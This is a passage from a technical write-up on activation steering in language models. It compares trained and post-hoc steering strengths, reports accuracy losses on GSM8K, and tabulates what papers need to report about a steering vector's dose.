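| Vector and coefficient trained together | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Trained together, added to four prompt tokens only | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.06 |

Training the coefficient worked better than choosing it afterwards in all three models. With a second objective, based on preferences between answers, training it helped in two models and made almost no difference in Gemma 2 9B. Training still requires a search over learning rates and starting values, and the results are sensitive to both. But one search per model and layer is enough for all concepts, whereas choosing the coefficient afterwards requires generating hundreds of answers for every new vector.

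A learned strength depends on the training objective, and here the training examples rewarded the concept without penalising losses elsewhere. Adding the jointly trained vector at every token cut Qwen's accuracy on a short version of GSM8K from 97% to 7%. Adding a vector trained for four prompt tokens left it at 78%, and an instruction in the prompt left it at 93%. Gemma 2 9B fell from 93% to 9% with the first vector and to 68% with the second. The number of steered tokens can therefore matter as much as the coefficient.

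Steering only four tokens can work less well on long prompts. On the mathematics prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long, it expressed the concept less successfully than full steering in both Gemma models. In the smaller Gemma model, its overall score was 0.36, compared with 0.66 for full steering. In Qwen, steering four tokens did better than full steering, scoring 1.04 compared with 0.75.

### What a paper has to report

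To repeat a steering intervention, a reader needs to know the exact vector added and the layers and token positions where it was added. Comparing it with another intervention also requires knowing how large the vector was relative to that model's activations and how the experimenter arrived at it.

| What to report | Why the coefficient is not enough |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, layer, and position within the layer | The stream's length and the model's sensitivity change with all three |
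| Texts, token positions and estimator used for the vector | They determine its direction and its original length |
| Length of the vector before and after any rescaling | The same coefficient can mean any displacement |
| Typical length of the stream, with the texts and tokens used to measure it | The relative dose depends on it, and the first token can distort the mean |
| Steered tokens and number of steered layers | The same push at four tokens or at every token is a different intervention |
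| Any gate, rotation or renormalisation | The actual displacement may vary between tokens |
| Shift in outputs on named neutral prompts | Equal relative doses can disturb models unequally |
| Effects at every coefficient tried, including zero | One point does not show whether the dose was too small or too large |
| Search range, selection rule and data splits | A narrow range or reused test questions can favour one model or method |
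| Results for control vectors, and their cosines with the real one | Part of the effect may come from any push, and shuffled vectors may contain the trait |

A usable description of the dose in the worked example from the start would be: "We added a mean-difference vector of length 4, with coefficient 2, to the residual stream after layer 13 at every generated token. The displacement was 8 and the unsteered stream had a mean length of 40 at generated tokens on the validation prompts, so the relative dose was 0.2." Publishing the vector at its original length would let others check these figures and recompute the dose under any other rule.
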